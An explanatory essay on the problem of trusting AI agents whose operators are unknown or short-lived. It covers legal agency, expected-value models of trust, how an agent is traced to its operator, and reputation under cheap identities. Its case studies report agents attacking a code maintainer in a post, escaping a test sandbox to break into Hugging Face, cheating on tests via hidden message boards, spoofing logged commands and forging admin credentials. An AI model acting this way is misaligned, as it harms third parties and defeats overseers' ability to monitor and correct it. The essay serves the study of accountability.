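# Trusting AI agents whose operators are unknown or short-lived

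## What a known operator provides and what is missing without one

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions toward a goal with limited human direction. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out (sending an email, filling in a form, running a command), and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and buy things, and individuals run them too. Much of what makes an agent safe to deal with depends on its operator, the person or business running it, rather than on the software. Other people can look up a known business, phone it and, if necessary, sue it. An agent is harder to trust when its operator is unknown or won't be around for long.

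### The parties to an order

Suppose a box maker gets an email from an AI agent ordering $210 worth of cardboard boxes for a bakery chain, with payment due thirty days after delivery. The bakery chain is the *principal*, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. The chain pays a procurement company to do its purchasing. That company is the *operator*, the party that started the agent, gives it instructions and can switch it off. A third company, the *model provider*, supplies the AI model that the agent runs on. The box maker is the *counterparty*, the party the agent deals with, which could also be another agent.

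The principal and the operator are often the same, as when a baker runs an agent on her own laptop, and some of the literature uses one word for both. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's Gradient Institute, defines the principal as the party whose authority the agent acts on and who ultimately answers for its actions when they are traced back. The distinction matters because the party that can stop the agent may not be the one that owes money as a result of its actions.

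Lawyers used the word "agent" for people long before it was applied to software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes legal agency as one person's authority to create legal relations between a principal and outsiders. For example, when a purchasing manager signs a contract for her employer, the employer owes the money. Calling software an "agent" does not guarantee that anyone is legally bound by its actions in this way.

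### What the operator supplies

A known operator first gives the box maker information about how the agent is likely to behave. The sociologist James Coleman treated trust as a kind of bet, and one of his examples in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1982) comes from the London merchant bank Hambros. On a Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned to ask for £200,000 within half an hour, because an Amsterdam shipyard wouldn't release his ship without it. The manager arranged it without a contract or any paperwork. The main unknown in such a decision is the chance of repayment, and a banker collects information so that the estimate is clearly high enough to lend or low enough to refuse. The box maker can do the same on a small scale by looking up the procurement company's accounts or asking other suppliers whether it pays. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) makes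 the same point in legal terms. A seller has to judge whether the buyer is solvent and able to perform, and disclosure of the principal makes that judgement possible.

A good record can save a counterparty much of the effort of checking an agent's work. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how often AI agents paid to check a teammate's work. The more capable models checked a proven partner roughly 60–85% less than the same models did without memory of the past, while the smaller models barely adjusted. Knowing which product an agent is gives a counterparty limited information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. So the box maker learns little about the software from a name, and mostly learns about the operator, such as whether it pays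 its bills.

A known operator can also correct the agent. If the agent orders 2,000 boxes when the bakeries need 200, the operator can stop it and fix the instruction so that the next order doesn't go wrong. The box maker can refuse the order, but it can't stop or change the agent itself and has to call someone who can. Even a known operator may lack a good way to stop an agent. Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop controls for 20 of the 30 agents. Four others ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them, and on some business platforms the only choice was to halt every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

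A known operator also gives people someone to recover losses from. In the Hambros story, the Amsterdam bank confirmed within three minutes that the money was at the shipyard's disposal. It didn't have to judge the shipowner, because Hambros would owe the £200,000 if he defaulted. Coleman calls Hambros a guarantor, as opposed to an adviser, who loses only credibility when the advice turns out badly. A known operator can act as guarantor for its agent. The law of agency tends to put principals in this role because, as *AI Agents and the Law* explains, outsiders could not trust agents at all if principals could keep the profits from their agents' deals and disown the harms.

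Recovering damages is never certain, even from a known party. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, principals who want to avoid liability typically argue that no agency relationship existed or that the agent exceeded its authority.

### Hidden, short-lived, changed or split

"We don't know who's behind it" can describe several situations, and they take away different things.

A *hidden* operator exists, and may be watching the agent closely, but the box maker doesn't know who it is. The box maker therefore loses information and recovery, because it has no accounts to look up and nowhere to send a claim. Correction is weaker but still possible, since the operator can step in if it notices the trouble itself.

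Under long-standing law, a human agent who doesn't reveal who they are acting for is usually liable on the contract. Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) calls the principal "unidentified" if the seller knows that one exists but not who it is, and "undisclosed" if the seller takes the agent for the buyer. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that a seller who can't assess the principal is presumably not relying on the principal alone, and a seller who doesn't know there is a principal can only be relying on the agent. When the agent is software, there is no such person to hold to the contract, and Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability, the usual deterrents, don't apply to an AI agent. The box maker may not even realise that it is dealing with an AI, because 21 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied had no documented practice of disclosing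 this by default.

A *short-lived* operator can be visible on the day of the order. The box maker has a company name and a working phone number, but three weeks later the company has dissolved, or the contractor who ran the agent has moved on. Recovery is no longer possible because the debtor has vanished before the invoice falls due. Correction is also lost if the agent keeps running with nobody attending to it, which makes it an *orphaned agent*. Reid and colleagues describe how this can happen inside a company when someone shuts down a supervising agent and the agents it launched keep running unseen. Information is less affected, because even a month-old company has a thin record that describes the party the box maker is dealing with.

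An agent's record becomes a less reliable guide when its operator changes. Suppose an agent pays its bills for two years, and then the procurement company that operates it sells the account. The email address and order history stay the same. Somebody can still stop the agent and pay for its next mistake, so correction and recovery mostly survive, though the old and new operators may each insist that the other owes last month's debt. But counterparties lose information, because the record now describes someone else's conduct. A good record also lets them check less, which becomes a weakness here because a counterparty that has stopped checking has no particular reason to start again on the day of the sale.

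Control may also be split among parties who are all known, solvent and still in business. HubSpot Breeze, one of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined in detail, lets a business assemble its own agents by filling in templates. HubSpot runs the platform, OpenAI supplies the model, and the business chooses the instructions and the events that trigger the agent. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the business can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. Correction suffers most because each party can repair only its own part, and Breeze was also one of the four agents with no documented stop option. No party has all the information about what the agent did. Recovery becomes a dispute over whose part failed, though the box maker is at least dealing with companies that can pay.

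Confusing an operator that hides its identity with one that is short-lived leads to the wrong remedy. Proof of identity solves the first problem but does very little about the second, because a dissolved company pays nothing even if its name has been verified.

### When the deal is still worth making

Coleman's bet comes with a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the trusted party behaves well, G the gain if it does and L the loss if it doesn't. Someone with no particular taste for or fear of risk should go ahead when the odds of good conduct, p/(1 − p), exceed L/G. His formula has no separate term for getting money back afterwards, and that is often the operator's main contribution. So let R be the amount the counterparty can expect to recover from the operator after a bad outcome, averaged over the chance of finding it, winning the claim and collecting. The expected value of the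 deal is then

pG − (1 − p)(L − R)

and this is positive when

p > (L − R) / (G + L − R).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the boxes cost the firm $200 to make and ship and sell for $210, so G = 10 and L = 200. If the firm knows the procurement company and expects to recover $180 on average when an order goes bad, then R = 180 and the threshold is 20/30, or 67%, so the firm can tolerate one bad order in three. With no operator to pursue, R = 0 and the threshold rises to 200/210, or 95%, so the firm can tolerate only one bad order in twenty-one.

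Each of the operator's contributions affects a different part of the formula. Information changes the estimate of p. Correction mostly shrinks L. If a phone call stops the order when only half the boxes have gone out, L falls to 100 and the threshold drops to 91%, even with R = 0. Recovery is R, and if it covers the whole loss, the threshold falls to zero, which was roughly the Amsterdam bank's position. A higher margin also lowers the threshold. A seller who stands to gain $100 on the same $200 of boxes needs only 67% with no recovery, the same as the thin-margin seller with a nearly full guarantee. Anonymous agents are therefore a worse problem for businesses that earn little on each sale and could lose the whole shipment.

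James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objects that Coleman's version of the rule takes p as given, without explaining where it comes from, and that it treats refusal as the only alternative to trust, when people can also monitor, insure or go to court. The first objection is especially important here because p and R aren't independent. An operator that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them, so removing recovery probably lowers p as well as raising the threshold. The illustration holds p fixed, so it probably understates the effect of losing recovery.

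James models an employer who can either trust a worker or pay to check on him. A checked worker is more likely to do the job because he loses his wage if he is caught shirking. If nobody behind an AI agent stands to lose anything, checking the agent's orders can still catch a bad one before it ships, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to send fewer bad ones.

### How much governance the agents share

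The box maker was dealing with a stranger's agent, but many agents never do. In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent, as when a company runs coding agents on its own private codebase. The organisation trusts the agents by provenance, since it deployed them and knows where each one came from. It has the information about them and can correct them in house, and it does not have to pursue an outside party for any loss.

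Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from an intermediary such as a marketplace. The framework mediates trust and binds everyone taking part. It can replace some of what a familiar operator would have provided, using a shared identity system for information and a dispute process for recovery. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian government's plain-language summary of the report, compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because the two national regulators and two air traffic control systems involved work within one framework.

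In *open environments*, nobody governs the whole environment. Trust is "verified or absent", and each side distrusts the other by default, containing and checking every interaction. Participants can voluntarily adopt common standards for identity and reputation, but Reid and colleagues judged that infrastructure largely immature.

An organisation's tier depends on its own deployment decisions rather than on how capable its software is, but its customers can still upset the classification. A firm may build a service agent for human customers and think of the system as entirely its own, but once a customer connects an agent, the firm is exchanging messages with software it doesn't govern. The trouble with operators described above can also occur in the first tier. An employee who leaves while their agent is still running has orphaned it, even if every agent there belongs to the same company.

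Reid and colleagues found that multi-agent coordination by design was "rare" in industry in mid-2026. Organisations had many agents but weren't deliberately connecting them, apart from coding tools that hand pieces of a job to helper agents. The researchers had not yet seen a company link agents across several of its own business functions, let alone with another company's agents. Where agents did deal with other firms, they were often dealing with a human. The company Pactum's agents, for instance, negotiate for Walmart with suppliers, who were still represented by people. Reid and colleagues based these findings on conversations with a selection of companies, including online marketplaces, insurers and startups, and they thank ten people for those conversations. This evidence is a decent guide to what those firms were building, but it can't be used to estimate the percentage of companies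 coordinating agents.

Agents used outside industry were less restricted. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in January 2026, could check its user in for a flight or work through a company's customer-service system without a prior list of acceptable counterparties. Individuals can start such an agent without a risk department's approval, and Reid and colleagues observed that consumer agents were beginning to use companies' customer-facing services.

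## Tracing an agent back to its operator

Suppose the box maker ships the $210 order and nobody pays. The bakery chain says it never authorised the purchase, and emails to the sender's address bounce. The box maker now has to establish which agent placed the order and who operated it, a problem called *attribution*. An email service, a hosting company, an AI company and perhaps a bank each hold some of the information it needs, and most of them have never dealt with the box maker.

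### From an action to a responsible person

The trail has seven links. The *action* is the order, which came from an email *account*. The agent got into the account with a *credential*, a digital proof of identity or permission such as a password or an access token. Its software ran on a *machine* with an internet address and sent requests to a *model provider*. A *paying customer* paid for those requests, and a *responsible person* set the agent running or had the job of watching it.

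| Link | Who holds the record | Who may demand it | How the link breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The business or website on the receiving end | The recipient already has it; others need its consent or a court order | The log is thin, or the recipient deletes it |
| Account | The email service or platform | Police and courts; the public sees only the profile | The sign-up details are false |
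| Credential | The service that issued it | The account's owner, police and courts | Somebody stole it, or many agents share it |
| Machine | The hosting company or internet provider | Police and courts | Traffic passes through a relay, or the machine existed only briefly |
| Model provider | The provider, often for a limited time | Its customer, police and courts | The model runs on the operator's own computer, or the operator uses several providers |
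| Paying customer | The provider's billing department and the payment company | Police and courts | A reseller paid, or somebody used a stolen card |
| Responsible person | The customer's own organisation | Its managers, and courts once it is a party to a case | The person has left, staff share a login, or the agent obeyed somebody else |

The box maker can ask any of these companies for help, but they will usually want a legal order before they hand over a customer's details. In the United States, a claimant who doesn't know the operator's name can often sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for a subpoena, a binding demand for records, against the email service. The reply may contain only an internet address, which calls for a second subpoena to a hosting company, and possibly more after that. Hiring a lawyer to do this wouldn't be worthwhile for a $210 dispute. Each subpoena also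 takes time, and a company may delete the relevant logs before it arrives.

Small chances of failure add up over a chain this long. If each of the six steps between the seven links had a hypothetical 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the box maker would reach a person only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Real steps aren't independent, because an operator who gives a false name at one link will probably hide at the others too. So a careful operator is much harder to trace than the 53% suggests, and a careless one is much easier.

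Investigators can easily stop at the model provider and miss the operator. The law firm Steptoe describes cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which separate agent runs, most of them using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, left instructions and files for later agents in a public code repository. An outsider who somehow recognised the model would have gone to Anthropic, but the institute was running the tests.

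Identifying an agent's owner may not reveal who told it to act. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira describes a two-week laboratory exercise in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had their own email accounts, files and lasting memory. Some agents complied with people who weren't their owners. To find out whose instruction an agent followed, an investigator needs the messages it received, and often only the operator has all of them.

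### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. The agent then published a 1,100-word post attacking him personally. The post and the agent's account on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, were public, so Shambaugh immediately had the first two links in the chain to the operator, but no others.

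Shambaugh asked readers for forensic tools, and one reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub, as he explains in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The hit piece went up eight hours in. Shambaugh took this activity as good evidence that software was acting autonomously, which seems right, since a person would have had to sleep. It is much weaker evidence about who wanted the hit piece, because an operator could have messaged the agent at any point in those 59 hours. He also plotted the activity by time of day, but much of it was in response to other people, and he thought the pattern mostly reflected when American users were online.

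Shambaugh also needed a way to tell the real operator from a prankster. He asked anyone claiming to run the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Only someone who controls the account can do this, and they don't have to give their name.

Someone did come forward, anonymously. Shambaugh's follow-up, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), notes that this person could upload to the agent's blog. That is decent evidence of control over the blog. The rest of the story depends on the person's word:

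- The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software.
- It was an OpenClaw agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers, so no one company had the full picture.
- Supervision consisted mostly of replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me".
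- The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went up. One line of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which looks like a slip for "did not".

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction, review or approval. In that case, the operator may have written the agent's combative personality file, which included the line "Don't stand down", or the agent may have made the file combative through its own edits. He estimated a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

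Shambaugh's evidence for the first explanation includes the speed of the long posts, their factual errors, and the agent's later apology. He also noticed that the operator's statement used curly apostrophes while the agent's posts used straight ones, which suggests that they had different writers. But the apostrophes can't show whether the operator asked for the attack, and he had no activity logs beyond GitHub. He acknowledged that the statement and the personality file might be "completely made up". His percentages are one well-informed victim's judgement, based partly on evidence from the operator, who is under suspicion.

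If the agent did use several providers, its misconduct would be harder to spot, because each company would see only fragments of what it was doing. But each company may also have an account and a payment record for the operator, so an investigator with subpoenas would have more places to look. A victim without subpoenas wouldn't know which companies to ask. Shambaugh points out that many people already run open models on their own computers, and in that case there may be no provider to ask.

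The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator never explained why. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. The account then became inactive. The operator never gave a name. Shambaugh had found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them private because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

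### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had far better records of its attacker. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and got in using software flaws and credentials they found online.

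The company had logged more than 17,000 events. It used AI models to reconstruct the timeline and identify which credentials the intruder had touched, finishing in hours what would usually take days. It could tell that the activity came from many short-lived sandboxes (temporary, walled-off computing environments) and that the intruder had staged its controls on public services. But it didn't know which model was behind the agents, or whether it was a commercial model or an open one running on the attacker's own hardware. The company named no operator and reported the matter to the police.

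The operator was OpenAI, which didn't know this either. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents had been taking a cybersecurity test and were looking for material that would help them pass. A monitoring alert on 27 June had led staff to the test, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it. The agents were in Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI heard about the break-in and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

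Two days later an alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files from an account at a third company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the Organization 1 account in its own investigation, along with the network name of OpenAI's internal package server. OpenAI went public the next day. It had taken OpenAI nine days from the first production break-in to learn that it was the operator.

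Following the credentials alone would have led to the wrong people, because the agents had obtained logins belonging to ordinary Hugging Face users. The machines were also misleading, because one agent worked partly from a test application that another customer was hosting on Modal, a cloud company. The package server's name and the shared Organization 1 account were better evidence, and they became useful once the two companies shared their findings.

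OpenAI also had an attribution problem internally. Many test runs used the same credential for the package server, so OpenAI couldn't tell from the credential which agent had made a request, even though it had designed the environment's controls partly to prevent "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions".

Outside researchers later established much of what had happened among the agents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the period from 26 June to 13 July. They describe this work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises their finding that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and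 about 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face couldn't have produced those figures from its own logs, which recorded what reached its servers but not what the agents told each other. The investigators also needed OpenAI's help, and according to MINT Research, major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

### Joining separate logs

Hugging Face and OpenAI could connect their records because the same credentials and account name appeared in both. Usually, two companies' records share no such identifiers. The box maker's email service logs an account, an internet address and a time, while the model provider logs a customer number, the text of a request and a time. Neither has any reason to record the other's customer numbers, so an investigator may be able to match the records only by time.

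Times can still narrow the search a great deal. Suppose a provider has N customers, and a fraction f of them happen to be active in the few seconds around any given action. After k actions, the expected number of innocent customers who match every one is about

N × fᵏ

With a million customers and f at 1%, about 10,000 innocent customers would match one action, about one would match three, and practically none would match five. This assumes that customers' activity is random and independent, which isn't true of a customer whose agents run around the clock and so match every action. Still, an agent as busy as MJ Rathbun would leave plenty of actions to compare. Getting the records searched is harder, because the victim has to guess the right provider and then persuade it, or get a court to force it, to look through private customer data before deleting it.

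A shared identifier would let investigators match entries across several logs without guessing from their times. The operator's software could attach a random number to each task, and every service the agent used would log it. But an agent could omit the number or copy another agent's. The number also identifies only a task, so somebody would still have to keep a list linking it to an operator, which is a reason to issue identifiers in advance.

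Signatures make copying harder. The software developer Simon Willison describes how ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web for its users, signs its requests under a standard published in February 2024. OpenAI's system signs details of each request with a private key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key, which it fetches from OpenAI's site. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed details. Willison calls this a "rock-solid" way to recognise the product's traffic, but the signature doesn't tell the website which ChatGPT user sent the agent.

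A signed log can also be false. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents developed a way to appear to run one command while secretly running another. The outside investigators found successful spoofing in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Research. If OpenAI had signed those transcripts as they were written, the signatures would have proved that nobody altered them later, but the transcripts would still have contained the false commands. A signature also stops proving who signed once somebody else has the key. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's research systems recovered a signing key and issued themselves administrator credentials, which the package server accepted as genuine.

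### Volunteers searching from outside

Some outsiders without access to private logs have tried to identify agents. On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki, work done partly under contract for the Nightingale Collective. They had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-used German-language wiki. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they had been using the wiki to share answers to a timed test. Almost all the messages survived because the wiki saved its edit history.

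The agents said they were OpenAI's, but this is weak evidence because they also impersonated the wiki's moderators. Their internet addresses were little help because the agents used commercial cloud services and Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The visitor records were more useful. Addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped editing the next day, apart from brief activity on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-linked addresses visited. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had found the message board and probably intervened. This is a good inference because an operator can stop its own agents, which a curious visitor usually can't do.

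Similar behaviour was not enough to show that these were the Hugging Face attackers. Fortune (2026) pointed out that both groups had set up a message board for cheating on tests, one on the wiki and the other on an OpenAI file-sharing service. Von Arx and her colleagues nonetheless thought the two were probably separate swarms. They also had only the agents' posts to work from, while OpenAI had the agents' internal reasoning, which would have revealed much more about what the agents were trying to do.

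Other people started looking within hours. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and told it to search elsewhere for the same fingerprints, such as the odd names the agents gave themselves and phrases they reused. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat service Discord. By 10 September, the group said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class.

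Other counts from that week differ. The wiki report had added 10 previously undisclosed sites, while *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) put the number at 12 or more. The lists may overlap, so the counts can't be added together.

Most of the Swarmchasers' finds consisted of only a handful of posts, and much of the material had not been independently confirmed. A reused phrase can connect two sets of posts, but it can also come from two customers using the same model, or from a person copying posts that are now famous. The volunteers hadn't traced most of the new sites to any company. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

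### How much depends on the operator

Outsiders in these cases identified much of what the agents did and which accounts they used, but had more trouble identifying the operators. They heard from MJ Rathbun's operator because the operator chose to write a statement, and Hugging Face learned who had attacked it after OpenAI got in touch. The main exception is the German wiki, where researchers used public data to work out which company was behind the agents. This was unusually easy because OpenAI is a large company with recognisable internet addresses, and its staff visited the site. Someone running a single agent from a rented server wouldn't leave that kind of trail.

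An operator that is willing to help may still be a poor source of information. OpenAI's agents were leaving messages about Hugging Face on the company's own package server from 8 July, but OpenAI didn't connect them to the break-in until 20 July. Axios reports that only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents involved considered alerting the company, and none did. Cooperation helps only if the operator has kept usable logs and somebody is reading them.

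Courts can compel an uncooperative operator to give a victim its records. Steptoe points to Rule 34 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs the documents and data that a party to a lawsuit must hand over, and argues that the notes agents write to each other could have legal consequences. But the rule works best once the operator is a party to the case, which means somebody has already identified it. The rule also can't recover logs that no longer exist.

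Most deliberate attacks will probably be harder to trace than the cases researchers have studied. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), a study for the security group Cisco Talos, explains that OpenAI's agents left public traces because the limits of their test environment led them to improvise with public websites. Attackers who build their own systems for running agents largely avoid those websites, so their victims will have fewer traces to follow.

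## Reputation when identities are cheap and operators change

A seller that can't trace an agent to its operator can still keep a record of how the agent behaved. If a box maker warns other suppliers that an agent didn't pay, and they turn down its next orders, the operator loses business even though nobody knows who it is. Several groups are now building registries that list AI agents with ratings of their past dealings. But a bad rating hurts an operator only if it is still around to lose business and can't easily register again under a new name.

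### How a bad record deters cheating

Suppose an operator makes $10 on each honest deal its agent does, with one deal per period, and could make an extra $50 by leaving a single bill unpaid. If it does, every supplier hears about it and refuses to deal with the agent again. Let v be the profit on an honest deal and g the extra gain from cheating. The operator values a dollar next period at δ dollars today (δ is its *discount factor*), and it has a chance q of still being active next period. A deal t periods from now is then worth (δq)ᵗv today. Adding up all the future deals gives the amount a cheat would lose, so honesty pays if

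δqv / (1 − δq) ≥ g

With δ = 0.95 and an operator that is certain to stay in business (q = 1), the future deals are worth $190, nearly four times the $50 it could steal. If q falls to 0.8, the operator will do only four more deals on average. Its future deals are then worth about $32, so cheating pays. With these numbers, deterrence fails once q drops below about 0.88.

The box maker usually can't observe q, because a contractor who plans to close on Friday can have the same spotless record as one who plans to stay for years. An operator that knows which deal will be its last has no future business to lose by cheating on it.

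Suppliers also have to share what they know. If the agent buys equally from 20 suppliers and only the one it cheats stops selling to it, the operator loses a twentieth of its future business, or $9.50, and even the operator with q = 1 does better by cheating. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, makes a similar comparison for a game in which players meet at random. If players share reputations, honest play can continue if they value the next round at least half as much as the current one. If each player remembers only its own partners, the weight players must give the next round, relative to the current one, rises towards 1 as the number of players grows.

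### Returning under a new name

*Whitewashing* means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. An AI agent may need only a new email address and account to do this.

Take an operator that is certain to stay in business, and suppose that suppliers trust newcomers at once. After cheating, it comes back in the next period under a fresh name and earns $10 a deal as before, so the $190 is no longer at stake. Its only loss is the cost of the new identity, F, which it pays next period and which is therefore worth δF today. Honesty pays if δF is at least g, or

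F ≥ g/δ

which is about $53. The cost doesn't have to be a fee. If suppliers gave every newcomer such poor terms that its first six deals earned nothing, the operator would lose about the same amount.

Honest newcomers also have to pay the $53 to join. A firm that needed only five deals would make about $45 from them, so it wouldn't join.

A fee can also fail to deter short-lived operators. With q = 0.8, the operator might not be around to pay for a new name, so the fee has to rise to g/(δq), or about $66. But this operator can expect to earn only about $42 from a fresh name before it disappears. It won't buy one at that price, so it cheats and leaves, losing only the $32 of future business that was already too little to deter it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of AI agent markets that places itself in the literature on cheap pseudonyms, identifies conditions in which reputation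 alone is not enough and shows how financial penalties can change an agent's incentives. To deter an operator that is about to leave, a penalty has to come out of money it has already handed over, such as a deposit.

### The price of distrusting newcomers

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much cooperation can survive when people can change names freely. They recount a 1998 newspaper story about a woman who pretended to have an eating disorder in an online support group. After members found her out, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, was banished again, and joined a third group. After a similar deception, a group for parents of premature babies started verifying newcomers, and the suspicion put some of them off.

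In their model, the system pairs its members at random in each period, and each member either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1, while two cheaters get nothing. After each period, newcomers replace a fraction α of the members. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a member who takes a new name looks exactly like a newcomer. Members also occasionally cheat by mistake.

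If members had to keep their names, they could refuse to cooperate with a cheat in the next period, and this threat would sustain almost complete cooperation. The threat fails when members can change names freely, because a cheat can return under a new one. The members could instead agree that a single act of cheating ends cooperation for everybody. This deters cheating for personal gain, but one mistake, or one person who enjoys causing trouble, then ends cooperation for the whole community.

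In Friedman and Resnick's more durable arrangement, "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with established members, who cheat them part of the time. An established member who cheats when the arrangement doesn't allow it loses everyone's cooperation and must start again as a newcomer. When a tenth of the members leave each period, established members must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time to make starting over unattractive.

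The average payoff is then about 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under full cooperation. If a tenth of the members leave each period, the community loses about 5% of the possible benefit, and if a quarter leave, it loses about 14%. Each newcomer's net loss is fairly small, a little over half the value of one cooperative deal, but faster turnover means more people bear it. Short-lived operators therefore cause losses for other newcomers, including honest ones.

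The main theorem is that no other stable arrangement does much better. Punishing newcomers only after a period in which somebody cheated would spare them very little. In a community of 10,000 with one mistake per thousand actions, about ten people make a mistake every period, so newcomers would almost always face punishment. The proof applies to large populations with a small but persistent rate of mistakes, and to α below 0.3. It also assumes that members don't know in advance when they will leave and that the public history is accurate. Real ratings are less accurate than the proof assumes. eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback, apparently because they feared getting it in return.

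In practice, newcomers' dues are milder. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and in the online trade in Magic game cards, traders without a reputation had to send their cards first. The box maker could make an unfamiliar agent pay before delivery instead of thirty days after. A genuinely new bakery would then lose a month's credit because the box maker can't tell its agent from a returning cheat's.

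Charging for names makes it possible to trust newcomers, but a single fee rarely suits everyone. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which losing a given sum matters a hundredth as much to a wealthy member as to a poor one. If a tenth of the members leave each period, their payoffs imply that deterring the wealthy member takes a fee of about 111 units, while a poor member can expect to earn at most 10 units in a lifetime. Operators of AI agents range from hobbyists to some of the richest companies in the world, so a fee large enough to deter the companies would probably keep the hobbyists out.

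Friedman and Resnick prefer a pseudonym that its holder can't replace. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and issues at most one name per person for each community, using cryptography so that even the intermediary doesn't know which name went to whom. Proof-of-personhood credentials are now meant to provide something similar. Using such a name is in effect a promise not to start over, so others can reasonably be suspicious of anyone who declines to use one.

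### One operator with many identities

An operator can also use many identities at once and present them as independent, which is called a *Sybil attack*. The identities can rate each other, outvote honest users, or act as references that all give the same glowing report.

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, proved how hard it is to prevent this without a trusted authority. In his model the participants begin as strangers and can only exchange messages over a shared network. Two identities can directly prove that they belong to different parties only by performing some task that a single party could not. A system might, for example, give every identity a computing puzzle to solve within a minute. Douceur showed four ways in which such checks fall short:

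- Someone with 500 times the computing power of the weakest participant can pass as 500 participants.
- If the system checks identities at different times, even the weakest participant can collect an unlimited number, because it can reuse its computer for each new puzzle.
- If the system accepts anyone whom three existing members vouch for, an attacker with three accepted identities can vouch for as many more as it likes.
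- If honest members do their checks at different times, an attacker can satisfy them in separate groups. With 300 honest members and three vouchers required, one weak computer can obtain 100 identities.

These attacks can be ruled out only if all participants have nearly identical resources, the whole system checks every identity at the same time, and each identity must be vouched for by more participants than there are bad ones. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system. The condition on resources seems especially unlikely to hold for AI agents, since one operator may rent a data centre while another uses an old laptop.

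Douceur's result doesn't apply once an authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party. The authority may be easy to overlook. A system that identifies machines by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that allocate addresses, and a site that asks for a payment card relies on banks. He warned designers to keep track of these dependencies, because a change outside their system can remove the protection.

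### What the Moltbook count establishes

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did almost nothing to limit fake identities. Agents post, comment and vote there, and they build up reputation as points called karma. *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), a report by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes how its researchers found an access key to the whole database in the code that the website sends to every visitor. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 owners, or roughly 88 agents for each. Nothing limited how fast anyone could register agents, so a short program could have created millions. The site also could not check whether an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one by sending an ordinary web request.

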